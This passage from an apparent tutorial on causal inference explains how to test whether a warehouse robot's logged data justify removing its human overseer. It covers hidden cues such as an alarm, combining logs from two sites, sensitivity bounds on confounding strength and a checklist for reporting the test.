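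The evidence comes from a small model and a synthetic game, and the formal analysis of hidden information covers only a single step. A wrong guess in the game also does no harm, whereas an overseer may have been preventing serious harm. If the overseer keeps stopping the warehouse robot during retraining, the new log under-represents alarms as the old one did, and harm still follows only 1.3% of the uninterrupted clear-path moments. If the overseer steps back, harm occurs at the true rate of 3.5%, or about 276 times in 8,000 clear-path moments. Retraining is therefore appropriate in a simulator that includes the real forklift movements, or in a test area with a soft dummy.

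### Combining data from two sites

A company may want to use old logs at a new warehouse where it has no log yet. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, propose a way to do this with logs from two other sites. Both logs must include a side variable *W* that the agent's action does not affect, such as the amount of forklift traffic. At site 1, actions and traffic must lead to harm in the same way as at the new site. At site 2, traffic must be distributed as at the new site. The expected harm at the new site is then:

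E_new[*Y* | *O*, do(*A*)] = Σ_w E₁[*Y* | *O*, *w*, do(*A*)] · P₂(*w* | *O*)

Overseers at site 1 may still have reacted to hidden cues, so estimating the first factor also requires an instrument there.

In a simulated one-step problem, the full method's error fell from about 1.7 with 250 examples per site to 0.085 with 16,000. Versions without the instrument or without one of the sites levelled off between 0.24 and 0.37. In a simulated five-step problem, the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible policy fell from 0.119 with 1,000 recorded runs per site to 0.005 with 32,000. Without the instrument, the shortfall stayed near 0.055.

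Liao and colleagues built the simulations to satisfy their assumptions, so the results don't show how often real logs satisfy them. A company would need evidence that each site matches the new one in the required respect, which is hard to get before the robot has worked there. The method would also give a correct average only, because the robot still could not hear the alarm.

### How strong a hidden cue would have to be

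If none of these corrections is possible, the tester can calculate how strong a hidden cue would have to be to reverse the decision. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. A common version is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which limits how much a hidden cue *z* can change the odds of an intervention. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) applies such a limit to the policy that produced the data. For an overseer, it is:

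1/Λ ≤ [P(*I* = 1 | *O*, *z*) / P(*I* = 0 | *O*, *z*)] ÷ [P(*I* = 1 | *O*) / P(*I* = 0 | *O*)] ≤ Λ

In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), setting Λ to 1 means there is no hidden confounding. On a clear path in the warehouse, the odds of a stop are 0.90/0.10 = 9 during an alarm and 0.064/0.936 = 0.068 on average. The alarm's strength is the ratio of these odds, about 132.

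Suppose the company would let the robot drive on clear paths without an overseer if harm followed at most 2% of moments. In the log, harm follows 1.26% of the uninterrupted moments, which make up 93.6% of the total. Nobody knows what would have happened in the other 6.4%. However, *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) uses a simple bound for this kind of problem, which here means that the unknown harm rate is at most Λ times the observed one. The highest possible overall rate is then:

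0.936 × 1.26% + 0.064 × Λ × 1.26%

This reaches 2% when Λ is about 10, so the decision would be wrong only if harm were at least ten times as common in the moments when the overseer stopped the robot as in the other moments. The replay described earlier found harm in 35% of the moments when the overseer stopped the robot, about 28 times the rate in the others, so the company should keep the overseer.

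Without a replay, the tester has to judge whether a strength of 10 is plausible. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes choosing Λ from prior beliefs or by comparison with observed features. The comparison can be falsely reassuring. A cluttered path raises the odds of a stop to 3.7 times the warehouse average, and with Λ at 3.7 the highest possible harm rate is only 1.5%. But the alarm affects stops far more than clutter does, as warnings designed to make people act often will. It is safer to ask overseers what would make them stop the robot at once.

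A strong cue isn't necessarily related to harm, since the telephone also has a strength of 132. An analysis can allow for this by also limiting the cue's effect on the outcome. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), for example, considers a hidden factor that can double both the odds of bail and the odds that a defendant misses the trial.

The tester also has to say which measure of strength the analysis uses. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) contrasts the marginal sensitivity model with an older one by Rosenbaum, which directly compares two cases with the same observation. By Rosenbaum's measure, the alarm's strength is 441, the ratio of the odds of a stop with the alarm (9) to the odds without it (0.0204).

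The calculation leaves out sampling error. With 13 harmful events in 1,000 uninterrupted moments, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate extends to 2.2%, so the company could not justify removing the overseer even if there were no hidden cue. The calculation also treats each moment separately. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) extends the model to sequences of decisions, but assumes that the hidden variable's value at each step doesn't depend on its earlier values, which would be false for an alarm that lasts ten seconds.

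### What a report of the test must state

- Every input the agent's policy received, including its history, and anything the overseer could perceive that the policy could not.
- The number of overseers, episodes and separate interventions, with the reason for each exclusion.
- How the tester dated the overseer's decisions and split the data.
- The model's score on held-out data, the score from the base rate, and the evidence that a better model would not improve it.
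- Each candidate cue, the smallest effect the test could probably have detected, and the results of the positive and negative controls.
- The outcome used to measure harm, and how the tester dealt with the intervention's own effect on it.
- The sites, overseers and policy versions covered by the test.
- The strength of hidden cue that would reverse the decision, and the reasons for thinking such a cue likely or unlikely.
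- The action chosen, and the changes that would require a new test, such as a new forklift route.
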